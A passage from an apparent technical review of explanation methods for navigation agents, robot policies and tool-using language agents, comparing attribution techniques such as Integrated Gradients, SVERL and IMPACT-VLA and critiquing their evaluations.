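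They tested six methods on two agents, the transformer Rec-VLN-BERT and the recurrent network EnvDrop. Both agents choose their next location from a short list, so each decision is still a classification. Instructions in the Room-to-Room dataset (R2R) average 30 tokens, and those in the English part of the more detailed RxR dataset average 113. Chen and colleagues erased 4 tokens in R2R and about 25 in RxR, which is how many human annotators had marked on average as the basis for one step. They averaged the results over deleting the tokens and replacing them with a placeholder. The table shows the percentage of decisions that flipped in buildings the agents had not seen in training, where a higher number is better:

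| Method | Rec-VLN-BERT, R2R | EnvDrop, R2R | Rec-VLN-BERT, RxR | EnvDrop, RxR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 28.7 | 21.3 | 47.2 | 38.5 |
| Attention corrected for vector length | 29.4 | 26.7 | 49.7 | 43.2 |
| Plain gradient | 36.3 | 25.1 | 54.5 | 48.3 |
| Gradient times input | 35.4 | 47.5 | 46.9 | 76.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 36.0 | 38.6 | 50.1 | 67.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 48.1 | 49.4 | 73.4 | 72.0 |

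Integrated Gradients was best or close to best in every column, and raw attention was worst or close to worst. The figures for RxR are higher partly because a larger share of tokens was erased, 23% compared with 13%. Chen and colleagues did not include a random ranking, so the table doesn't show how many decisions would flip after erasing random words.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to attention. Erasing a word from the start removes everything it contributed, including what reached the state at earlier steps, while the attention weights at step t cover only what the agent reads from the words at that step. The result therefore shows that these weights only partly account for the decision, but not that they misrepresent the current step. Forcing the actions may also make the agent follow a route that contradicts the edited instruction.

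Chen and colleagues then erased the words that annotators had marked for each step in R2R. This changed 36.7% of Rec-VLN-BERT's decisions, compared with 49.1% when they erased the same number of words chosen by Integrated Gradients. For EnvDrop, the figures were 28.3% and 50.2%. The words that people consider the reason for a step are therefore a worse guide to what these agents rely on than the words Integrated Gradients chooses. Chen and colleagues tested only explanations over words and left images to later research.

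### Heat maps for four newer agents

Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, studied pictures as well as words in four VLM-based agents: CorrectNav, AwareVLN, DualVLN and NaVILA. They compared heat maps from Integrated Gradients with maps from ISS, which blurs random regions and measures the change in movement. The agents choose discrete actions, such as a short step forward or a small turn, so the researchers measured this change by calculating where the actions would take the agent and comparing positions and headings. For Integrated Gradients, they used the average log-probability of the agent's output tokens as the target score.

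At 200 decision points, they marked by hand the regions that mattered for choosing the next action. Precision is the share of a map's highest-ranked pixels that fall inside the marked regions:

| Agent | ISS, top 1% | Integrated Gradients, top 1% | ISS, top 50% | Integrated Gradients, top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| AwareVLN | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
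| DualVLN | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| NaVILA | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

For three of the four agents, the strongest points of the ISS maps agreed clearly better with the annotations. The gap was close to zero for NaVILA, and at the widest cut-off it was small or reversed for all four agents. A random ranking would score about the same at every cut-off, because its score would be roughly the share of the picture that people had marked. The Integrated Gradients scores for DualVLN are also nearly constant, falling only from 0.42 to 0.40.

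These figures measure agreement with people, not faithfulness. Makowski and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients did worse because gradients fade over the long path back through the network. But if the agents relied on scattered details, its scattered maps would be correct. Deleting the regions that each method ranks highest and comparing the effects would help decide between these explanations. Makowski and colleagues also conclude that the agents are about as sensitive to irrelevant cues as to relevant ones. This follows only if the maps are faithful and the annotators marked everything that could properly influence the decision.

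They ran a similar test on words, deleting one, three or five at a time at 100 decision points. The word with the highest ISS lay in the relevant part of the instruction in 51% of cases for CorrectNav and 34% for NaVILA. For AwareVLN, all scores were zero in 48% of cases. The words may still have influenced the model in those cases, because a deletion can make "turn left" less probable without changing the chosen action, and the score is computed from chosen actions.

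Token Activation Map, which matches image patches to output words, showed a different weakness. It gave fairly clear maps for "screen", "stairs" and "door" but diffuse ones for "move forward", which does not name an object in the image. An agent may move forward because the corridor is clear, because it has not yet reached the door, or because it has just completed a turn. The evidence could be a stretch of empty floor or an earlier view, so a diffuse map is not necessarily wrong. A more specific question would be why the agent moved forward rather than taking a particular other action. The relevant evidence might be the distance to the door if the alternative was stopping, or a wall if it was turning left.

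### Explanations that miss the stage of the route

An agent following a long instruction should rely on different words and landmarks as it proceeds. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* found that the heat maps from Token Activation Map hardly changed along a route, which it calls instruction-stage insensitivity. Maps for different stages had an average similarity of 96.8%, where 100% means the same pattern. The distribution of attribution over the words also changed little, with a divergence of 0.02 between decisions, where 0 means identical.

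The cause could be the explanation method or an agent that does not keep track of its progress. Evidence from another agent, NaVIDA, makes the method a plausible cause. Hou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Verify then Steer*, measured how NaVIDA's attention was distributed over the parts of an instruction just before it chose an action. On a successful route, the attention moved from the first part to the last. But agents do not track their progress perfectly. *From Routes to Steps* (2026) reports that four agents all improved when they were told which part of the instruction was currently active. NaVid's success rate rose from 42.5% to 47.4%, and NaVILA's from 54.3% to 55.4%.

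*Explaining Navigation Decisions*, from October 2026, proposes a method that takes the stage into account:

1. For the current picture and each stored one, take the attention from every instruction word to every image patch. Multiply each weight by the gradient of the chosen action's logit with respect to it, and keep the positive products. Adding these up over layers and heads gives a table of words and patches for each picture.
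2. Add up each word's values over all patches and scale the totals so that they sum to 1. The result, pₜ(i), is the share of word i in picture t.
3. Calculate the average position of these shares in an instruction of L words, from 0 for the first word to 1 for the last: μₜ = Σᵢ pₜ(i) × (i − 1) / (L − 1). This number estimates the stage that the picture belongs to.
4. Give each stored picture a weight proportional to exp(−|μ − μₜ| / 0.25), where μ is the stage of the current picture. Pictures from a similar stage count most.
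5. Average the word shares of the stored pictures with these weights to get p̄(i). Multiply word i's row in the current picture's table by 0.7 + 0.3 × p̄(i).
6. Add up the table over the words to get a heat map, and weaken isolated bright patches unless they are closely tied to a particular word.

Suppose the current picture has a stage of 0.8, a stored picture of the television has a stage of 0.7, and a stored picture of the pool table has a stage of 0.1. The stored pictures' weights are 0.92 and 0.08. If the averaged share is 0.5 for "television" and 0.05 for "pool", the method multiplies the rows for those words by 0.85 and about 0.72, so the evidence for the television gains a little relative to the evidence for the pool table.

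The correction is usually smaller than this. The shares add up to 1 over the whole instruction, so with 30 words the average share is about 0.03 and most rows are multiplied by about 0.71. The stored pictures therefore change the current map only slightly. If the television appears only in an earlier view, it will not show up in the current map, but the tables from step 1 can still mark it in the stored picture. These tables cover only the attention from instruction words to patches, so they leave out anything the agent reads directly from the picture when it chooses the action.

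The study compared the method with three others on NaVILA. To measure faithfulness, it masked the highlighted regions, recorded how much the log-probability of the chosen action fell, and subtracted the average fall for random masks. To measure agreement with the instruction, it calculated what share of the highlighted area showed relevant objects. Higher is better for both, and the table shows faithfulness multiplied by 100:

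| Method | R2R: faithfulness | R2R: precision | RxR: faithfulness | RxR: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEX-AR | 14.5 | 9.1% | 21.1 | 7.0% |
| Token Activation Map | 14.9 | 7.1% | 23.3 | 6.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 17.7 | 35.9% | 27.8 | 28.6% |
| Stage-aware method | 32.0 | 43.7% | 28.5 | 42.4% |

Grad-CAM, the older classifier method, beat DEX-AR and Token Activation Map, two methods built for VLMs. Its lead in precision was large because the other two gave diffuse maps, and precision penalises any highlighted area that does not show a relevant object. Its lead in faithfulness was small, since masking the regions they highlighted affected the agent's choice almost as much as masking those highlighted by Grad-CAM.

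The new method has a clear lead in faithfulness on R2R but almost none on RxR. On RxR, masking the regions it identified reduced the probability of the chosen action to about 75% of its value under random masks, compared with 76% for Grad-CAM. The study combines the two measures into what it calls an F1-Score. The new method leads on this score by 34.1 to 28.2 on RxR, nearly all of it due to higher precision.

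Precision is a weak test of stage awareness. The study took object labels from the simulator and used CLIP, a language-and-image model, to weight each category by its similarity to the whole instruction. The pool table therefore counts as relevant even after the agent has passed it.

A comparison of partial versions of the method also suggests that stage awareness contributed little to the scores. Without the stage weighting or the final filter, the method scored 26.6 for faithfulness and 41.8% for precision on R2R, already ahead of Grad-CAM on both. Adding the stage weighting raised these to 27.8 and 43.3%. Most of the improvement over Grad-CAM came from the first step, which multiplies attention by its gradient.

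The new maps did change more along the route, with a similarity of 57.4% between stages. But random maps would also change from step to step, so low similarity is useful only if the changes match what the agent relies on. Chen and colleagues' test could check this for words by erasing those that the method ranks highest at step 5, forcing the agent along its original route, and seeing whether its decision changes more at step 5 than at step 2.

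The study also used the maps to suggest causes for three failures. In one, an agent had to pass a stove on its way into a dining room but turned towards the stove. The attribution gave more weight to "stove" than to "passing by", which suggests that the agent recognised the landmark but neglected the action. This hypothesis is reasonable but needs a test, such as replacing "passing by" with "walking to" and checking whether the agent's choice stays the same.

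### Does the agent use what it has stored?

A heat map over earlier pictures makes sense only if their content matters to the agent. Makowski and colleagues tested whether it does by blurring the stored pictures, starting with the oldest. They placed the agents at fixed points along the correct route and measured how the predicted movement changed. For CorrectNav and DualVLN, it changed more at later points on the route and when more pictures were blurred. The effect was weaker for AwareVLN and NaVILA.

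They then let the agents complete routes with blurred memories:

| Agent | No blurring | Oldest 50% blurred | Oldest 90% blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 56.0% | 50.0% | 35.8% |
| DualVLN | 48.5% | 44.0% | 21.6% |
| AwareVLN | 58.2% | 49.3% | 15.7% |
| NaVILA | 50.0% | 48.5% | 14.2% |

CorrectNav's movements were sensitive to blurring, but its success rate fell the least. AwareVLN's movements were less sensitive at fixed points, but its success rate fell the most. A change in the predicted movement therefore does not show whether the new movement is worse. The percentages are consistent with 134 attempts per setting, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the losses at 90% are too large to be explained that way.

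*MOON* tested the effect of the memory's content separately from that of its length. It stopped four agents when they had strayed more than two metres from the route, then let them continue either with their visual history or with it cleared. Clearing the history raised success from 13.7% to 28.6% for these strayed agents, but lowered it from 76.0% to 48.3% for agents still on the route.

The obvious explanation is that pictures from the wrong route mislead the agent. To test this, *MOON* took agents at least ten steps past the point where they strayed. With the full history they succeeded in 13.1% of attempts, and with none in 26.3%. Removing only the pictures taken after they strayed gave 16.3%, so those pictures explain only a small part of the harm. The study also replaced the history with others of the same length:

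| History given to an agent that has strayed | Success compared with no history |
|---|---|
| Its own | −13.2 points |
| Its own, in shuffled order | −13.0 points |
| One from another scene | −12.5 points |
| Copies of the current picture | −8.7 points |
| Noise | −7.7 points |

Most of the harm therefore came from having a long history, whatever it showed. *MOON* links this to a tendency to keep going straight. After a forward step, agents that had just strayed continued without turning 48% of the time, compared with 11% after their history was cleared and 2% for an expert that knew the shortest path. The study suggests that the agents learned this from expert demonstrations, in which a long history usually meant that the route so far was correct.

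If the number of stored pictures makes an agent go straight, no region of those pictures is responsible, but any heat map will still highlight something. The blurring test by Makowski and colleagues cannot reveal the effect either, because a blurred picture still counts towards the length of the history. On the route, however, content did matter, since shuffling the history or replacing it with one from another scene lowered the success of all four agents.

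The same issue complicates an experiment by Hou and colleagues on 100 failed routes. NaVIDA's attention often reached the end of the instruction although the agent had made little progress towards the goal. When the researchers replaced stored pictures from the wrong route with grey ones, attention moved back to earlier parts of the instruction in over 91% of tests. They concluded that the agent had mistaken those views for signs of progress. But attention also moved back when they deleted the oldest pictures, and deleting the whole history had by far the largest effect. The position of the attention may therefore depend partly on how much usable history the agent has. Greying the same number of pictures from the correct route would help separate the two explanations.

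An agent can also store a useful picture without using it. In *ReInsVLN*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) restarted agents shortly before their first wrong action, with the same history but different prompts. Of 198 attempts, 40 succeeded without an added prompt, 53 with a general reminder to be careful, and 64 with a prompt to review the history and follow the instruction. A faithful map of the original decision would not highlight an unused landmark, so it could not show that the agent had the information it needed. The evidence that reviewing the history helps is limited, because the review prompt also repeated the task and its 2.3-point lead over the general reminder across all 812 cases could be chance.

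Editing the history can show more directly that a policy uses specific content from it. In *SimpleMemVLA*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a robot-arm policy that receives its recent past as a timestamped video. When they masked one completed pick-and-place movement in the video, the policy's count of completed movements fell by exactly one. When they inserted video from another run, the policy chose the target shown there. Before each movement, the policy writes a sentence naming its current subtask, and the stored video can influence the movement only through the network's internal representation of that sentence. Researchers can therefore read the sentence as a sign of what the policy took from its past, although the representation can carry more information than the words express.

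## When each action changes the next input

A heat map for one movement explains a single call to the policy, but a robot's owner usually wants to know why the cup did or didn't end up on the plate. The policy is called dozens more times between that movement and the end of the attempt. In a closed loop, an early error can shrink, because the next picture shows that the gripper is off course and the policy steers back. The error can also grow until the attempt fails.

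### Movement, path and outcome

Suppose someone replaces one of the robot's inputs for a moment, then lets the attempt continue with normal inputs. They could measure how much the next movement changed, how far the gripper later strayed from its original path, or whether the cup still reached the plate. These measurements can disagree, as in three invented cases where the robot would otherwise always succeed:

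| Input replaced | Change in the next movement | Distance from the original path two seconds later | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front camera, early in the reach | 4 cm | 0 cm | 100% |
| Wrist camera, as the fingers close | 0.5 cm | 1 cm | 10% |
| Joint readings, while carrying the cup | 2 cm | 8 cm | 100% |

In the first case, the gripper lurches sideways and then returns to its course. In the second, a deviation of half a centimetre makes a finger knock the cup over, and the gripper continues along nearly the same path without it. In the third, the robot carries the cup around the other side of a bowl and still puts it on the plate. ISS, which measures changes in single movements, would rank the front camera first, but only the loss of the wrist camera affected success.

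Recorded images don't include what the cameras would have seen after a different movement, so they can't show what an agent's success depended on. When Chen and colleagues tested explanations for navigation agents, they forced each agent along its recorded route to isolate one decision. To study success, researchers have to let the agent choose its own route in the altered run.

### Dividing the reward instead of the action

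In reinforcement learning, the expected return measures performance as the total reward that an agent can expect to collect from a given situation onwards. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) proposed dividing the expected return among the features that the agent observes, an approach they call SVERL (Shapley values for explaining reinforcement learning).

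*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives an example that shows how this differs from explaining an action. A driverless car meets two junctions, the first with a sign that points right and reads 10 miles, and the second with a sign that points left and reads 2 miles. The car loses 1 point for each turn and earns 10 for reaching the destination. At the first junction, both turns lead to routes of equal length, so the car collects 8 points either way. At the second, a left turn leads to the destination for a total of 9 points, and a right turn leads off the map for a total of −1.

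Suppose the car follows the arrow when it is visible and otherwise turns at random. Hiding the first arrow lowers the probability of a right turn from 1 to 0.5 but leaves the return at 8. Hiding the second arrow has the same effect on the action but lowers the return from 9 to an average of 4. The arrow's Shapley value for the action is therefore 0.5 at both junctions, while its value for the return is 0 at the first and 5 at the second.

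SVERL needs a rule for how the agent acts when it can see only a set C of its features. Beechey and colleagues reject placeholder values, because an agent that never met them in training has no reason to treat them as missing information. They average the agent's behaviour over real situations instead:

π_C(a | s) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) × π(a | s′)

Here s_C is the visible part of situation s, π(a | s′) is the probability of action a in situation s′, and p(s′ | s_C) is how often the agent is in s′ when the visible part is s_C. To explain the outcome from s, the method has the agent act on partial information in s and normally everywhere else. The expected return under this arrangement replaces the model's output in the Shapley formula. A global version hides the features in every situation.

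This rule avoids unnatural inputs, but it makes SVERL measure which observations carry useful information, which may not be the ones the policy uses. On the car's usual route, 10 miles always appears with a right arrow, so the distance alone reveals which way the car turns. The rule therefore gives the distance half the credit, even if the car's software uses only the arrow. Similarly, a robot's wrist camera could receive credit for information that the policy takes entirely from the front camera.

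The 2023 paper also criticises earlier studies that applied SHAP to an agent's own estimate of its return. In a small grid where the best move is always north, the agent's vertical position gets a Shapley value of −0.5 in the bottom row because it predicts a longer journey. Yet hiding the position would not lower the agent's return, since it would still go north. The Atari maps that highlighted the displayed score when the target was a Q-value may likewise show what helps predict reward rather than what helps the agent earn it.

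Some SVERL values are surprising, such as the negative value for seeing the passenger's destination before the pick-up in a simulated taxi task. Beechey and colleagues trace this to cases where the agent sees the destination but not the passenger's location, which makes it more likely to drive straight to the destination. Because the value averages over such cases, it does not mean that an agent with all its inputs would do better without the destination.

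The examples are small because exact computation has to cover every set of features and every situation. *BXRL* (2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 features, whereas an Atari screen of 80 × 80 pixels has 6,400. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains neural networks to estimate the values. Outcomes are the hardest to estimate because each combination of a situation and a set of visible features defines a slightly different agent with its own expected return. The 2023 paper suggests grouping features to reduce their number. For a robot, the natural groups are its cameras, joint readings and instruction.

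### Re-running the robot with IMPACT-VLA

IMPACT-VLA, which Kim and Park introduced in September 2026, divides a robot's success among such groups and also among stages of the task. It has five steps:

1. Run the policy once with normal inputs and keep a successful attempt.
2. Divide the attempt into phases at points where the movements change character.
3. Treat each combination of a phase and a modality as one player, such as "wrist camera in phase 3".
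4. Return the simulator to the starting state and run the policy again with the inputs of some players replaced. The cameras take new pictures of wherever the robot now is.
5. Record whether the robot succeeds, and credit the players with changes in success.

To find the phases, Kim and Park compare each component of the movement before and after a candidate point:

C = √(n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) × |m₁ − m₂|

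Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of time steps on each side, and m₁ and m₂ are the component's average values, divided by its standard deviation over the attempt. A change counts if C is above 5. If the gripper command averages 0.8 for 40 steps and −0.8 for the next 40, C is √20 × 1.6, or about 7.2. The method then moves the boundary to the nearest call to the policy, because nobody can alter an input between calls. The policy in the study, OpenVLA-OFT, makes eight movements per call, so a change at step 43 becomes a boundary at step 40.

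Kim and Park studied 30 LIBERO tasks, half of which had five phases. Each player is one modality in one phase, so a five-phase task with four modalities (an outside camera, a wrist camera, joint readings and the instruction) has 20 players. To estimate the Shapley values, the software puts the players in a random order, starts with every input replaced, and restores the players one at a time, running a complete attempt at the task after each. If restoring the wrist camera in phase 3 turns failure into success, that player's contribution for this order is 1.

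Each order takes 21 attempts, one with everything replaced and one after each restoration, so 128 orders take 2,688 attempts. This is far fewer than the 1,048,576 possible combinations, but an attempt of up to 300 time steps can require 38 calls to the policy, so one task could need about 102,000 calls. On a real robot that took 30 seconds per attempt, including resetting the table, the attempts would last more than 22 hours.

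Even so, the estimates are rough. Kim and Park checked them on artificial games with known answers, where 128 orders gave an average error below 0.03 and a rank correlation above 0.89. But the values of all 20 players add up to at most 1, so they average at most 0.05. An error close to 0.03 could easily change which of two similar players ranks higher.

### Which inputs success depended on

In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important modality changed at least once between neighbouring phases. This number is less informative than it seems, because a random choice among four modalities in each of five phases would give the same one throughout in only 1 task out of 256. Kim and Park also count a change when two modalities tie in one phase and only one of them leads in the next. Of the 92 changes, 37 were to an entirely different modality or set of modalities.

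The patterns within each set of tasks are better evidence. In the Goal set, where the same scene allows several goals, the instruction contributed most at the beginning, and the wrist camera and joint readings contributed more later. This makes sense if the instruction selects a goal and the camera images then guide the arm towards it. It also fits Grant and colleagues' finding that OpenVLA-OFT nearly always failed these tasks when given an empty instruction. In the Object set, the wrist camera mattered relatively early and the outside camera more towards the end.

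Besides the average image, Kim and Park tried grey, blurred and noisy pictures as replacements. The rankings correlated with each other at 0.73 to 0.82. But the paper describes only one replacement for the joint readings and one for the instruction, which may have made the rankings more alike. All four kinds of picture may also have disrupted the policy because they were unfamiliar.

They then ran deletion and insertion tests in the closed loop. The deletion score is the loss of success after replacing the one to five highest-ranked players, and the insertion score is the success regained by restoring only those players. Higher is better for both:

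| Ranking | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| IMPACT-VLA | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Shapley values within each phase | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Leave-one-out, measured by success | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

On both tests, IMPACT-VLA clearly beat the ranking based on immediate change in action. A player's effect on the next movement therefore predicts its effect on success imperfectly, though much better than chance. The comparison favours the closed-loop methods because they rank players by the quantity the tests measure.

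The case for the full method over simpler closed-loop methods is weaker. The within-phase variant compares combinations of the four modalities in one phase and leaves all other phases intact. Its scores were not clearly different from those of IMPACT-VLA, and five phases have at most 80 such combinations, compared with more than a million for the full set. Leave-one-out, with only 21 combinations, did about as well on deletion but worse on insertion. Someone who only wants to know which inputs the robot cannot do without could start with leave-one-out.

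Dividing the task into phases helped somewhat. Replacing the modality that the method ranked most important lowered success by 0.948 with phases based on the movements, 0.931 with phases of equal length, and 0.915 with no phases.

### Success on a different path

A comparison across phases can show whether a later input makes up for the loss of an earlier one, which the within-phase variant misses. Kim and Park distinguish two kinds of recovery. In behavioural recovery, the later input brings the gripper back towards its original path. In functional recovery, the later input raises the chance of success by more than it would if the earlier input had been intact.

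Kim and Park examined pairs of players with a negative interaction, meaning that the later input mattered more without the earlier one. Functional recovery occurred in 81.3% of these cases, and in 62.5% it occurred without behavioural recovery. The high rate of functional recovery largely results from how they selected the pairs, so they don't treat it as an independent finding. The path's average distance from the original grew from 2.4 cm to 10.5 cm over these runs, which is more informative because it shows that a robot can succeed without returning to its earlier course.

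The path also sometimes recovered when success did not. Among control pairs with almost no interaction, the path recovered in 50% of cases but success in only 18.8%, so a return to the original path is poor evidence that the later input rescued the task. The distances need some caution because Kim and Park compare positions at the same time step, so a robot that follows the same path two seconds late counts as having left it.

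### What one simulated run leaves out

IMPACT-VLA takes its phases from one successful attempt and keeps their boundaries fixed in every later attempt. Suppose the robot originally grasped the cup between steps 80 and 120. If losing an early input delays it by 50 steps, replacing the wrist picture in the "grasping" phase affects the robot while it is still reaching. The resulting value describes the picture's effect during steps 80 to 120, not necessarily during the grasp. A different successful attempt or table arrangement might also have produced different phases.

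Starting from successful attempts also excludes the one the owner most wants explained, in which the robot reached for the blue cup. Kim and Park list failed attempts, other policies and real robots among the topics for future research. A simulator can return every object to its exact position thousands of times and check success automatically, but on a real table a person would have to do both by hand. The method also records each outcome only as success or failure, so a robot that knocks over a glass while moving the cup to the plate may count as a complete success.

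### Reading the log instead

Language agents that use tools also work in a closed loop. An airline's booking agent, for example, reads a customer's request, searches for flights, reads the results and changes a reservation. Each search result becomes part of the input for the next step. Such an agent leaves a readable log, or trace, of its actions, the tools' replies and often its written reasoning. A person or another language model can look for errors in the trace without running the agent again.

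*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with feature attribution. The first tests used classifiers that decide whether a job advertisement is for an IT position. When the inputs were altered slightly, the ranking of important words stayed fairly stable for a simple linear classifier (rank correlation 0.86) and less so for a small neural network (0.61). These correlations measure how consistent the explanations are, but not whether they are faithful.

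The agent study used 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web research tasks. GPT-5 read each trace without being told the outcome and marked whether the agent had violated any of six requirements, such as choosing suitable tools or keeping track of the current state of the task. In the airline tasks, state-tracking errors appeared in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Runs with such an error succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without one.

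These percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, but the paper elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes without explaining the difference. With the first counts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time, and the study examined six kinds of error, which makes a chance gap in at least one of them more likely. The web results are weaker still because they include only two successes. Poor tool choice appeared in 48% of the failures and in neither success, and the paper treats it as a decisive kind of error.

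Chaduvula and colleagues applied attribution to the airline runs by training a linear model to predict success from GPT-5's six marks, then using SHAP to explain that model. Following the customer's intent had the largest average influence (0.473), followed by state tracking (0.422) and correct use of tools (0.415). They conclude that attribution can summarise what tends to accompany failure but can't locate the fault in a particular run.

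The experiment doesn't test this conclusion properly. SHAP received only six yes-or-no marks for the whole run, not the agent's actual inputs, and no method could locate a faulty step from those marks. A fairer test would plant a known error, such as a wrong date in the fourth tool reply, and compare how reliably attribution over the text of the next step and a reader of the trace find it. Chaduvula and colleagues do acknowledge that GPT-5's judgements are subjective and that the method mainly supports conclusions about correlation.

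### The episode as the unit of explanation

In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues give a more general reason to explain whole sequences. They point out that an attribution may identify the features behind an action without showing how the action serves the agent's long-term objective, or how the agent would deal with its possible consequences. Suppose the robot moves away from the red cup to push a bowl aside. A faithful heat map would highlight the bowl, but the owner needs to know that the bowl was in the way of the robot's next movements.

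Automated planning has long had explanations of this kind. A causal link records that one action creates a condition that a later action requires, as when moving the bowl clears a path to the cup. A contrastive explanation compares the chosen plan with an alternative, such as reaching over the bowl. Baier and colleagues argue that researchers in planning, reinforcement learning and robotics should share such methods, since a single decision is a sequence of length one. But a planner works from an explicit model of what each action requires and achieves. A vision-language-action model (VLA) usually lacks one, so researchers have to infer the links from its behaviour.

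*Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a way to explain an agent's behaviour in terms of its goals. Researchers list goals the agent might have, record its behaviour, and estimate the probability that it will achieve each goal from its current situation. They call this probability an intention. For example, they might explain a driverless car's braking by saying that it had a high intention to avoid a collision. But the probability also depends on how easy the goal is. An intention of 0.5 is high if the best possible actions would achieve the goal half the time, and low if they would always achieve it. Montese therefore proposes comparing each intention with the highest value the agent could reach. Researchers also can't use the method to discover goals they didn't list.

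The main objection to trace-based explanations is that a trace records what happened but not why. If a booking agent cancels the wrong reservation at step 5, the trace shows the error and everything that followed, but not whether the agent chose that reservation because the tool listed it first, because the customer's wording was ambiguous, or for an unrelated reason. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend checking an agent's written reasoning against the logged actions. This can expose a contradiction, but reasoning that matches every action may still omit the cause.

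A longer unit of explanation therefore still requires experiments, just as Atrey and colleagues had to change the game to test claims about an Atari agent's strategy. Those experiments take less work with a trace, which helps identify where to intervene. For the booking agent, someone could restore the conversation to just before step 5, reverse the order of the reservations in the tool's reply, and let the agent continue several times. If it now usually cancels the other reservation, the order influenced its choice. An attribution over the words of that reply could identify the order as a possible influence beforehand, but it can't show whether the rest of the run would have gone differently.
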